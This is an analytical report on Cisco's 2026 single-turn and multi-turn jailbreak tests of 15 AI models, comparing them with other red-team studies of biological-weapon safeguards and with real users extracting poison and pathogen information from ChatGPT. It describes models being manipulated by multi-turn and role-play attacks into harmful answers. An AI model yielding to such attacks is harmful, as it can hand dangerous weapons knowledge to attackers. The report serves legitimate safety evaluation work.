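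Cisco's half-widths are probably too small for single prompts as well. Many of these prompts share a "procedure", Cisco's term for a template for manipulating the model in a particular way. A model that is weak against one template may fail on many prompts that use it. The half-width of ±2.11 points for Nova Lite is accurate only if each prompt is an independent example.

Comparisons between models partly offset this, because all the models received the same single prompts and their results can be compared prompt by prompt. Miller recommends this method because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and subtracting one result from the other cancels out that shared difficulty. Conley and Chang give only a separate half-width for each model, so their report may understate the uncertainty in each rate and overstate the uncertainty in some of the differences.

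None of this undermines the main contrast in the May results, because a gap of 80 points between two models is far larger than any half-width in the table. Differences of two or three points between neighbouring models, however, could easily come from chance.

The formula works worst for the harm categories, where a model usually faced only five attacks. If all five fail, *p* and the half-width are both 0, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to be safe. A model that gives in to 45% of attacks would still resist five independent attacks in a row about 5% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and also finds problems when the items come in related groups. Conley and Chang acknowledge that their approximation may understate the uncertainty for small samples, and they advise readers to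 treat category results as leads for further testing.

### Which way the limits could push the results

Conley and Chang explain that Cisco's team combined a broad range of subjects with prompts that already had high success rates, and made some of the prompts on violence and self-harm deliberately difficult for the models. These choices raise the measured success rates above what a random sample of harmful requests would produce.

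The rates may instead understate how often a determined attacker who keeps trying would succeed. Chang and colleagues noted in 2025 that even resending the same prompt may eventually work, because a model's replies vary. Conley and Chang also suspect that their collection contains too few long attacks and too few that involve outside tools.

The choice of prompts could also affect the ranking. A prompt's success rate depends on the models it was tried on, so prompts chosen for their high rates will make similar models look weak. They will also understate the weakness of any model whose developer has since trained it against similar prompts. Singhania and colleagues found that prompts from a public test had the lowest success rate of their four sets, and they suggest that developers may have trained their models to handle those prompts. Cisco's November study drew its single-turn prompts from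 a private database, which makes such training harder.

Errors in judging success could make a rate too high or too low. Conley and Chang used the success labels already in their data without rechecking them. They do not say how many labels came from software and how many from people, or which model wrote the attacks. In the November study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the multi-turn attacks and scored the replies. If Cisco used it again in May, a stronger attacking model might well have achieved higher rates.

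A judge that makes the same kinds of error for every model will tend to make their measured success rates closer together than the true ones. Suppose it recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. A model with a true rate of 5% then appears to have a rate of 9.25%, because most of the recorded successes are false alarms, while a model with a true rate of 80% appears to have one of 73%. The safest models would therefore look less safe than they are, and the weakest would look safer. Judges may also make different errors for different models, such as mistaking long, cautious answers for compliance, and this could change the ranking.

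These errors can be large. When Singhania and colleagues replaced their main judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Meta's Llama Guard 3, the measured success rates fell to between a fifth and a quarter of their previous level. Their manual review suggested that Llama Guard had missed many unsafe replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that automated judges sometimes departed from the researchers' definition of success, so they ran and checked the five attacks for their main analysis by hand.

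Even an accurate yes-or-no label doesn't show how much information a model gave away. Owiredu-Ashley used a five-point scale on which general, conceptual information scores 3 and specific, mostly usable detail scores 4. An attack counted as successful only if at least two of three judges gave it 4 or more. A looser rule would also have counted partial answers. The boundary between 3 and 4 is roughly the one OpenAI tries to enforce for biological questions.

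Cisco tested base models without product filters, so the rates it measured are probably higher than they would be for the finished chatbots, at least for the harms the filters cover. But a chatbot that reads web pages or controls other software also gives an attacker more ways to attack it, which Cisco's tests did not include.

The models may not have been entirely unfiltered, either. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley write in the announcement of Cisco's public leaderboard, which also tests base models, that some cloud providers apply filters that customers cannot switch off. If such filters were active in the May tests, the affected models would look safer than they are on their own, and the comparison between developers would be uneven.

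The May report's rates may also be out of date. Developers may have since corrected some of the weaknesses, which would make the published rates too high, and attackers may have found methods that the tests did not include, which would make them too low. Conley and Chang warn that the order of the models could change if they repeated the tests or ran more attacks. The report has no rates for the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI documented six weeks later.

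## Results for each of the 15 models

Multi-turn attacks succeeded against every model in the May report, at rates ranging from about one attack in 13 to nearly nine in ten. The table starts with the model that had the highest attack success rate.

| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 pp |
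| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 pp |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 pp |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 pp |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 pp |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 3.64% | 16.20% | +12.56 pp |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19–3.64% | 13.53% | +9.89 to +11.34 pp |
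| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 2.19–3.64% | 13.36% | +9.72 to +11.17 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | ≈2.6% | 12.97% | ≈+10.3 pp |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | ≈9.6% | 12.61% | ≈+3.0 pp |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | ≈9.6% | 12.18% | ≈+2.6 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 pp |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 pp |

Conley and Chang report single-turn rates between 2.19% and 3.64% for all five Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest rate and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, according to CSO Online's *AI models more vulnerable than claimed when faced with iterative attacks* (2026). The table gives the same range for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

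The single-turn rates marked ≈ are calculated from scores on Cisco's LLM Security Leaderboard, a public ranking launched in March 2026. According to Sambamoorthy and colleagues, a model's combined score is the average of the percentages of single-turn and multi-turn attacks it resists. Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* quotes a combined score of 89.1 for GPT-5.4 Mini. In the May report, this model resisted 87.82% of multi-turn attacks, so it must have resisted about 90.4% of single-turn attacks (2 × 89.1 − 87.82), while about 9.6% succeeded.

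That calculation assumes the scores did not change between March and May. Shvartsman quotes both rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and they match the May report after rounding. Cisco had apparently finished those tests two months before publishing the report.

### Two models account for half of the successes

The average multi-turn rate in the table is 27.5%, but the median is 16.20%, because Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro raise the average. Each model faced about the same number of attacks, so the two Grok entries and Gemini 3 Pro account for half of the successes. The other 12 entries have rates below 31%. The 88% in The Next Web's headline about biological weapons is an extreme result from one configuration of one model.

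Turning on that model's reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering, lowered the multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47% and the single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. Chance cannot explain the multi-turn drop of 44.83 points, because the margin of error on the difference would be only about 12 points even if all the attacks within a conversation always had the same outcome.

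Conley and Chang do not explain why reasoning helped. Perhaps the intermediate steps help the model detect where a conversation is leading, which would fit the larger effect on multi-turn attacks. But Cisco tested no other model both with and without reasoning, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Even with reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast had the third-highest multi-turn rate in the table.

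Help Net Security describes the non-reasoning mode as the default, which would make 88% the rate most customers faced. Conley and Chang do not make this claim. Cisco's leaderboard lists the two modes under separate model identifiers, which suggests that software developers choose between them by name.

Gemini 3 Pro, the only Google model Cisco tested in May, resisted attacks far less well than the models from the other two companies in the July demonstration. Across all kinds of harmful request, an attacker would need an average of 1.4 independent attempts to succeed against Gemini 3 Pro, about four against GPT-5.4 and about nine against Claude Opus 4.5.

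### Amazon's reversed results

Amazon's three models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts, a reversal that probably comes from differences between Cisco's two sets of attacks. Single prompts succeeded more than three times as often as multi-turn attacks against Nova 2 Lite, and a little over twice as often against Nova Lite and Nova Micro. CSO Online overstates the gap by reporting that it was more than threefold for all three models.

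Nova 2 Lite has the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models, but about a third of single prompts worked on it. An attacker would use whichever method works better, so each model can also be judged by the higher of its two rates. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 ranks best at 11.16%, followed by GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, and Nova 2 Lite drops to tenth. Its rates were still much lower than Nova Lite's in both tests.

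The Amazon models also dominate Cisco's single-turn results by subject, which pool all the models. Conley and Chang report the highest success rates for hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) and specialised advice (23.18%). Every model received the same 2,006 prompts, so adding up the rates in the table shows that the three Nova models account for about 58% of all successes. Developers whose models rarely fail on single prompts, such as Anthropic, can learn little about their own models' weaknesses from the pooled rates.

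### Newer and larger models were not always safer

Multi-turn attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against its smaller versions, Mini and Nano. On single prompts, however, the smaller models failed about three and a half times as often as GPT-5.4. Their lower multi-turn rates may be because small models lose track of a long manipulation, or because their answers are too poor for the judge to count as successful attacks. In the second case, they would be less useful to an attacker but no better at refusing.

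Claude Opus 4.6 had higher rates than Opus 4.5 in both tests. The multi-turn difference is 5.04 points, with a margin of about ±4.4 if the attacks are independent. Even a modest correlation between attacks in the same conversation would make the margin larger than the difference, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic's newer model was easier to manipulate.

The same calculation shows how little the order at the bottom of the table means. For two models with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and *n* independent attacks on each, the 95% margin on the difference is:

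margin = 1.96 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*)

Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 differ by 3.27 percentage points, or roughly 37 successful attacks on Nova 2 Lite and 52 on Claude. With 466 attacks on each model, the margin of error for the difference is about ±3.8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a seven-point lead for Nova 2 Lite to a small lead for Claude. A correlation of 0.2 within conversations would increase the margin to about ±5 points. Comparing the two models goal by goal might reduce it, but that requires Cisco's individual results.

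The five models from GPT-5.4 Mini to Claude Haiku 4.5 are even closer together, spanning only 1.35 points, or about six attacks out of 466.

Larger differences may depend on the choice of test. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 8.48 points apart in Cisco's results, well outside the ±5.1-point margin that would apply if the attacks were independent. But Jain and colleagues found the two models equivalent overall in a multi-round test of AI agents, with success rates of 11.1% and 8.3%, although their weaknesses differed.

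Conley and Chang suggest that organisations hold back a new model if its success rate rises by more than three percentage points on any of the three most effective single-turn templates or the three weakest subjects. They chose this threshold because it exceeds the largest margin of error for any model's overall single-turn rate, 2.11 points. But that margin is based on 2,006 prompts, and each template covers only a fraction of them, so a rise of more than three points on one template could be due to random variation.

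Cisco's leaderboard lists 55 templates, so an even split would give each one about 36 prompts. For the most effective template, which had a 37.5% success rate, the margin of error would then be about ±16 points. The common templates probably have more prompts, and reusing the same prompts for both versions of a model would make the comparison more precise. Even so, a three-point rise on one template would often be noise.

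### Biological weapons in the May tests

Conley and Chang mention six multi-turn harm categories by name in their written results, and biological weapons is not among them. Since five of the six rates come from 75 attacks each, it is easy to recover the number of successes:

| Category | Successes across all 15 models | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 46 of 75 | 61.33% |
| Human exploitation | 42 of 75 | 56.00% |
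| Forest exploitation | 38 of 75 | 50.67% |
| Branded content | 36 of 75 | 48.00% |
| Prompt extraction | 31 of 75 | 41.33% |
| Bomb threats | 2 of 54 | 3.70% |

The success rates do not follow the severity of the harm. Prompt extraction, which means getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, succeeded over ten times as often as attacks involving bomb threats. Among categories with at least 50 attacks, murder had the highest rate and bomb threats the lowest, though both are violent subjects, so the rate for biological weapons cannot be inferred from the rates for similar subjects.

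By August 2026, Cisco's leaderboard listed 96 multi-turn categories, including "bio_weapon", "nuclear_threat" and "poisoning" as well as plagiarism and television piracy. The list includes all six categories in the table. The May tests averaged about 97 conversations per model, or about one per category, and used the same five attack strategies that the leaderboard names. Cisco therefore most likely tried each strategy once on each subject, which would mean that each model faced about five attacks concerning biological weapons.

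Five attacks per model are far too few to measure how often attacks succeed. The true success rate could still be about 45% against a model that resisted all five, and if one attack succeeded, the 95% interval would run from under 1% to about 72%. Pooling the 75 or so attacks on all the models would narrow the margin of error to 11 percentage points or less under the usual formula, but the result would be an average over models as different as Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5.

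The overall rates also put little limit on how many of the biological attacks could have succeeded. With reasoning off, Grok 4.1 Fast resisted about 55 of its 466 attacks. Those could have included all five biological ones, even though 88% of attacks succeeded overall. About 37 attacks succeeded against Nova 2 Lite, and those could also have included all five. Both extremes are unlikely, but they fit the published totals.

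The single-turn tests are no more informative on this point, because Cisco's leaderboard sorts those prompts into 21 types of content, none specific to biological weapons. The closest is a broad type for violence and threats to public safety. Cisco could partly clarify this by publishing the number of attempts and successes in its biological category, without releasing any prompts or answers.

### Cisco's claim about labs' priorities

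In its summary of the May report, Cisco says wider gaps between single-turn and multi-turn rates "tended to come from" AI companies that publicly emphasise capability, while narrower gaps were more common among those that emphasise safety. Cybersecurity Dive called this one of the study's most significant findings and read the smaller gaps as a sign of greater effort to reduce risk.

Cisco does not list which companies it puts in each group or describe how it assessed their public statements. The report itself leaves the comparison out. Averages by developer give the claim some support:

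| Developer | Entries | Average difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | +55.3 pp | One model |
| xAI | 2 | +36.8 pp | +19.5 to +54.2 pp |
| OpenAI | 4 | About +11.6 pp | +2.6 to +21.9 pp |
| Anthropic | 5 | About +10.6 pp | +9.0 to +12.6 pp |
| Amazon | 3 | −31.7 pp | −34.7 to −26.2 pp |

GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano have the two narrowest gaps. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) wrongly attributes the narrowest gaps to the Claude family. All five models from Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company, have moderate gaps, and OpenAI's average gap is almost the same as Anthropic's.

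Cisco's explanation also does not easily account for differences within a single company. The same xAI model has a gap of 54 points with reasoning off and 19 points with it on, which the company's public statements cannot explain. OpenAI's four models span nearly 20 points.

Google's results are also hard to reconcile with Cisco's explanation. In November 2025, Chang and colleagues made a similar claim about open-weight models and used Google's Gemma 3 as their example of a safety-oriented design with more balanced results (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*). Six months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the largest increase of any model tested. Cisco could argue that Google built the two models with different priorities, but that would attribute the results to each model's design rather than to the company's public emphasis.

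The result also depends on whether one measures the gap in percentage points or as a ratio. Claude Opus 4.5 had a much smaller percentage-point increase than Gemini 3 Pro, but its rate grew fivefold while Gemini's grew fourfold. The rate for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off grew only 2.6-fold. GPT-5.4 had the largest ratio, at nine. A model that almost never fails on single prompts will tend to look bad when the gap is measured as a ratio.

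Neither measure is a good guide to safety, because a model that failed 60% of the time in both tests would have no gap. Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction. Eight of the 15 entries meet that criterion, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, but the hypothetical model would not.

The results support the narrower claim that Anthropic's models were consistently among the harder ones to manipulate in both of Cisco's tests. Five developers are too few to show whether the company's priorities caused this. Cisco has worked with Anthropic and, according to its guidance on defending against AI attacks, gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. These ties to companies it compares are another reason to publish the criteria behind any judgement of a company's commitment to safety.

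### Newer models and the leaderboard

According to CSO Online, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the latest versions when Cisco ran its tests. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI released on 16 and 23 April 2026, over a month before Cisco published its report on 27 May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated the following day.

By the July demonstration, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.6. The research organisation FAR.AI chose Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as four leading models to test in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July. The May report includes none of them. If Cisco's researchers used the newest chatbots in July, the May rates all describe older models.

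More replacements followed in the autumn. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, a test of hacking ability updated on 25 November, includes Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Grok 4.7. By December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all released successors to the models in Cisco's table, but Cisco's August list contained no Amazon Nova model newer than Nova 2 Lite.

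Cisco had continued testing, and its August list covers 107 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, and Grok 4.3 and 4.5. It does not include GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The list does not give scores, so it does not show whether the newer models resist multi-turn attacks any better.

The leaderboard's combined scores can hide large differences between models, so it helps to look at the single-turn and multi-turn rates separately. Applying Cisco's method to the results in the May report gives a combined score of about 54.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and about 53.8 for Nova Lite, both "Fair" on Cisco's scale. Yet Gemini gave in to nearly three quarters of multi-turn attacks and Nova Lite to under a third. Nova Lite gave in to more single-turn attacks, by a slightly larger margin, so the two differences almost cancel out in the average. Conley and Chang mainly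 advise reporting both rates, but the leaderboard ranks models by a number that combines them.

An undated edition of *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security company F5 Labs, suggests that the order may have changed considerably. It ranks Claude Sonnet 5 first with a score of 98.00, Claude Haiku 5.5 second and xAI's Grok 4.7 third with 93.31. Grok 4.7's high rank contrasts sharply with Cisco's results for Grok 4.1 Fast, but F5 uses a different measure, so the difference may be due as much to the test as to any improvement in the model.

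## What other safety tests found

Cisco's May tests left out most of the filters used in a finished chatbot, and the company published no separate rate for biological weapons. Other testers have partly filled both gaps.

### Open-weight models

Cisco's earlier study is the closest match in design. In November 2025 Chang and colleagues sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight open-weight models, then held adaptive conversations with them averaging five to ten turns.

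| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
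| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

The multi-turn rates average 64.21%, compared with 27.5% for the closed models in May. Chang and colleagues describe the increase over single prompts as two- to tenfold, but their figures show a 1.7- to 8.5-fold increase. Gemma, which had the smallest increase, has only about a billion parameters, so some of its apparent resistance may be an inability to answer difficult questions.

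The size of the study is unclear. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations across all models, or about 62 each, but covering the study's 480 combinations of strategy and goal would take 480 conversations per model. The percentages don't fit a total of 499 either, if each is a simple share of conversations. Llama's 87.02% requires at least 131 conversations, and the smallest numbers that could produce all eight percentages add up to 833. The 499 is therefore probably close to the number per model, which would make the margin of error for a success rate near 50% about ±4 percentage points instead of ±12.

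For open-weight models, a jailbreak rate also understates the risk, because an attacker can remove the safeguards instead of using prompts to get around them. Basic techniques can cheaply strip out refusal training, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025. Whoever runs the model can also switch off any filters, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

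### Weapons questions put to ChatGPT and Kimi

Nine months before the July demonstration, journalists obtained weapons instructions from OpenAI's models with a single reusable jailbreak prompt. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes hundreds of harmful responses about explosives and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The prompt worked 93% of the time on o4-mini, an older model still available in ChatGPT, and 49% of the time on GPT-5-mini. On two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b, it worked in 243 of 250 attempts. NBC gives no separate rate for biological questions, and its tests also included lesser harms such as bank fraud.

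GPT-5, then ChatGPT's flagship model, refused in all 20 tests. If the tests were independent, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. ChatGPT also moved free users to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours, so a person who kept talking could end up with a model that failed about half the time.

The latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok declined to provide biological, chemical or nuclear weapons information when NBC News tried the same prompt. This is good evidence that they resist that prompt, but another might have worked. OpenAI told NBC that such requests break its rules, that it may ban users who persist, and that it constantly refines its models. NBC withheld the prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the weakness in several of its models.

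In July 2026, the AI security testing company Mindgard discovered that it could get Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Vallance (2026) reported the finding for the BBC on 29 September in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*. Moonshot began an internal review, said it welcomed outside input, and told the BBC it was discussing the findings with Mindgard.

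Like the July demonstration, the Kimi case shows that failures happened but not how often. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that once the jailbreak works, the model will discuss any topic and even suggest other harmful ones. If so, Kimi's safeguards probably protected biology little more than any other subject.

### Filters built for biology

Some developers guard more heavily against biological misuse than against other harms, and experts take longer to get past those safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes the UK institute's search for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many harmful requests. On one model, his team needed about five hours to find such a method for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Between developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

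UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but finding them has become harder. Breaking the biological safeguards took ten minutes on one leading model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The tester used an already public attack on the first model but needed a new one for the second, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

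An outsider would probably need longer than these times suggest. OpenAI, for example, gave the institute's testers access to prototype safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections and enforcement so that they could examine individual parts. An ordinary attacker would have none of this help and could lose their account partway through.

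However, the hours measure only how long it takes to find an attack. Once someone publishes a working method, others can copy it in minutes until the developer responds, as the ten-minute result shows. The speed of repairs therefore matters about as much as the strength of the original filter.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that check the model's output in the context of the conversation. The company paid outsiders to try to get past the filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to find. The paper counts a weakness as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least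 half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a way to get all eight answered.

One weakness in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to show that the new filters are better than the old ones. Tests of Anthropic's previous system found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 weaknesses on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty may also have missed some weaknesses. In tests of an intermediate version, participants found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

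OpenAI's bounty has produced no comparable public results. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 and made the programme private and continuous (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required a winning prompt to get answers to five questions without triggering moderation. A confidentiality agreement covered every finding, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has won.

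OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised processors to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, according to its system card. Based on offline tests and internal and external attacks, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust, including in longer exchanges. Cisco found GPT-5.4 much weaker in longer exchanges than its single-turn rate suggested.

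FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking. FAR.AI published this four days after the Journal reported that Cisco had obtained biological-weapon information from Claude and ChatGPT. The two results are compatible even if the models were the same, because FAR.AI was testing for reliable jailbreaks and Cisco needed only one successful conversation with each chatbot.

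SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model with its biology filters off rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, while versions with full safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused every request even without the filters. The filters had compensated for a serious lapse in refusal training, the kind that Cisco's base-model tests would record as a high attack success rate.

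### What the filters cost ordinary users

In December 2025, Anthropic ran its new filters on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and the filters flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The first published version had refused 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues report 0.073% for their own version of the older design, so the improvement from the new design alone is probably much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

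Even a 0.05% refusal rate can be a heavy burden if the refusals fall on a few people. If one query in 200 concerned biology and all the refusals fell on those queries, the system would refuse 10% of biology questions, and hardly anyone else would notice.

Anthropic seems to have decided that a later model, Claude Fable 5, refused too much. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. FAR.AI had published its result for Claude Fable 5 nine days earlier, so the version that withstood its test presumably had the stricter filters.

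SecureBio tests how often models answer dangerous questions and refuse harmless ones with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts written by specialists and sorted by risk. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. SecureBio says the best models refuse more than 90%. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts in October 2026, rising to 57% in early November.

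Reducing unsafe answers doesn't have to mean more wrongful refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's newest filters also improved on its version of the older design in both respects, though the difference in weaknesses per attempt is statistically weak. The newest filters refused slightly more queries than two intermediate designs, which refused just under 0.04%.

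### Why the rates cannot be ranked

These tests do not share a scale.

| Test | What the testers counted | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Conversations that achieved a harmful goal of any kind | Percentage |
| NBC News | Answers to questions that a model should refuse | Percentage |
| UK AISI | A method that works across many harmful requests | Hours of expert work |
| Cunningham and colleagues | A method that answers more than five of eight weapons questions | Weaknesses per thousand attempts |
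| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | A reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks | Dollars |
| SecureBio | Refusals of high-risk biology prompts | Percentage |

NBC's prompt worked on GPT-5-mini 49% of the time, and Cisco's multi-turn attacks worked on GPT-5.4 Mini 12.18% of the time. These rates are hard to compare because NBC repeated one prompt that it already knew to be effective, while Cisco used hundreds of attacks on subjects as varied as murder and branded content. A safer model, a weaker set of attacks or a stricter judge could each explain Cisco's lower rate.

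GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied from test to test. It withstood FAR.AI's test and refused 66% of SecureBio's high-risk prompts, while OpenAI scored 94.3% of the model's responses to the most severe biology requests as safe. A response can be safe without being a refusal, which may explain part of the gap between the SecureBio and OpenAI figures. The safeguards also differed, because OpenAI runs its content tests on the model without the surrounding filters.

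The same model can also have different safeguards at different times. SecureBio found that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, and before its release, GPT-6.2 Astra went from rarely refusing one task to always refusing it. A fair ranking would require testing every model within a short period, with the same prompts, judge and settings. FAR.AI's test comes closest, but it covers only four models.

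### Where the tests agree

No tester has shown that any system can withstand a determined attacker. The best results, such as those for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, show that the systems resisted a particular amount of effort. The UK institute broke every system it examined, given enough expert time.

The evidence also indicates that protection depends heavily on the safeguards a developer builds. Using results from a public attack competition, UK AISI found that differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack, so a more capable model won't necessarily be safer. Davies attributes the larger gains to deliberate investment in filters and training. This fits the wide gaps between developers in Cisco's and FAR.AI's results.

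With good biological filters, a specialist can need hours rather than minutes to find a method that reliably gets detailed answers to many questions, and a novice would probably need much longer. A single answer is much easier to get, so Cisco's success within five turns in July doesn't necessarily conflict with this. The UK institute even found models that answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, in categories where they refused others. Cisco's three successes could be isolated gaps of this kind, or they could come from a method that would have worked on many more questions.

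## What company records show about real users

Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal article that also described the Cisco exercise. They used the ordinary product, with whatever filters and account checks OpenAI had in place, so their conversations are closer to real misuse than a staged test is. The public knows about these conversations only because OpenAI's monitoring detected them and people with inside knowledge told reporters.

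### The ChatGPT users

Pearl lists the Journal's sources as current and former employees of the major AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다* (이, 2026), a Korean account of the same article, adds that some users asked how to make pathogens more dangerous. One person who asked about making a toxic substance talked about using it on family members.

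The retellings differ on what the "hundreds" refers to. Pearl and The Decoder count users, while 이 counts inquiries, and one user can send many. Pearl dates the questions to the summer of 2025, but The Decoder counts from that summer onwards, which could mean almost a year. On any of these readings the group is tiny, because a few hundred people among several hundred million users is about one in a million. That is only mildly reassuring, since a biological attack needs very few people.

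Some of the answers were detailed. OpenAI employees thought that a person with high-school biology could follow them, and specialists in biology and terrorism judged some of them accurate enough to be dangerous. Not every user got an answer of that quality, and the number who did is not public. It is also unclear how the conversations the specialists read were chosen. If OpenAI's staff passed on only the most alarming ones, the specialists' verdict is weak evidence about the typical answer.

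Some users got past the refusals by making the request part of an invented family story, a simple form of the role-play that Cisco's researchers also used. OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards against such requests. According to The Decoder, employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, while executives, worried about blocking health researchers, told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often.

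The Next Web writes that the users "began asking" after the upgrade, which suggests that a more capable model attracted them. But OpenAI introduced extra safeguards for its new reasoning model at the same time, and better monitoring would have caught more users even if people were asking the same questions as before. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to run the newer detection system on conversations from before the upgrade, if it still has them.

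### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. Its stated rule, as Pearl summarises it, is to refer a case to law enforcement when it judges the danger to be credible and real-world. The company's wording was looser in 2025, when it listed involving the police "when appropriate" among its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. The Decoder notes that the law did not require OpenAI to report anything.

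A rule of this kind is reasonable in principle, because reporting every alarm would overwhelm the police with harmless cases. Novelists, worried parents and people testing the chatbot also ask about poisons, and OpenAI's biology filter raises many false alarms. But OpenAI alone decides what is credible, and outsiders cannot check its decisions.

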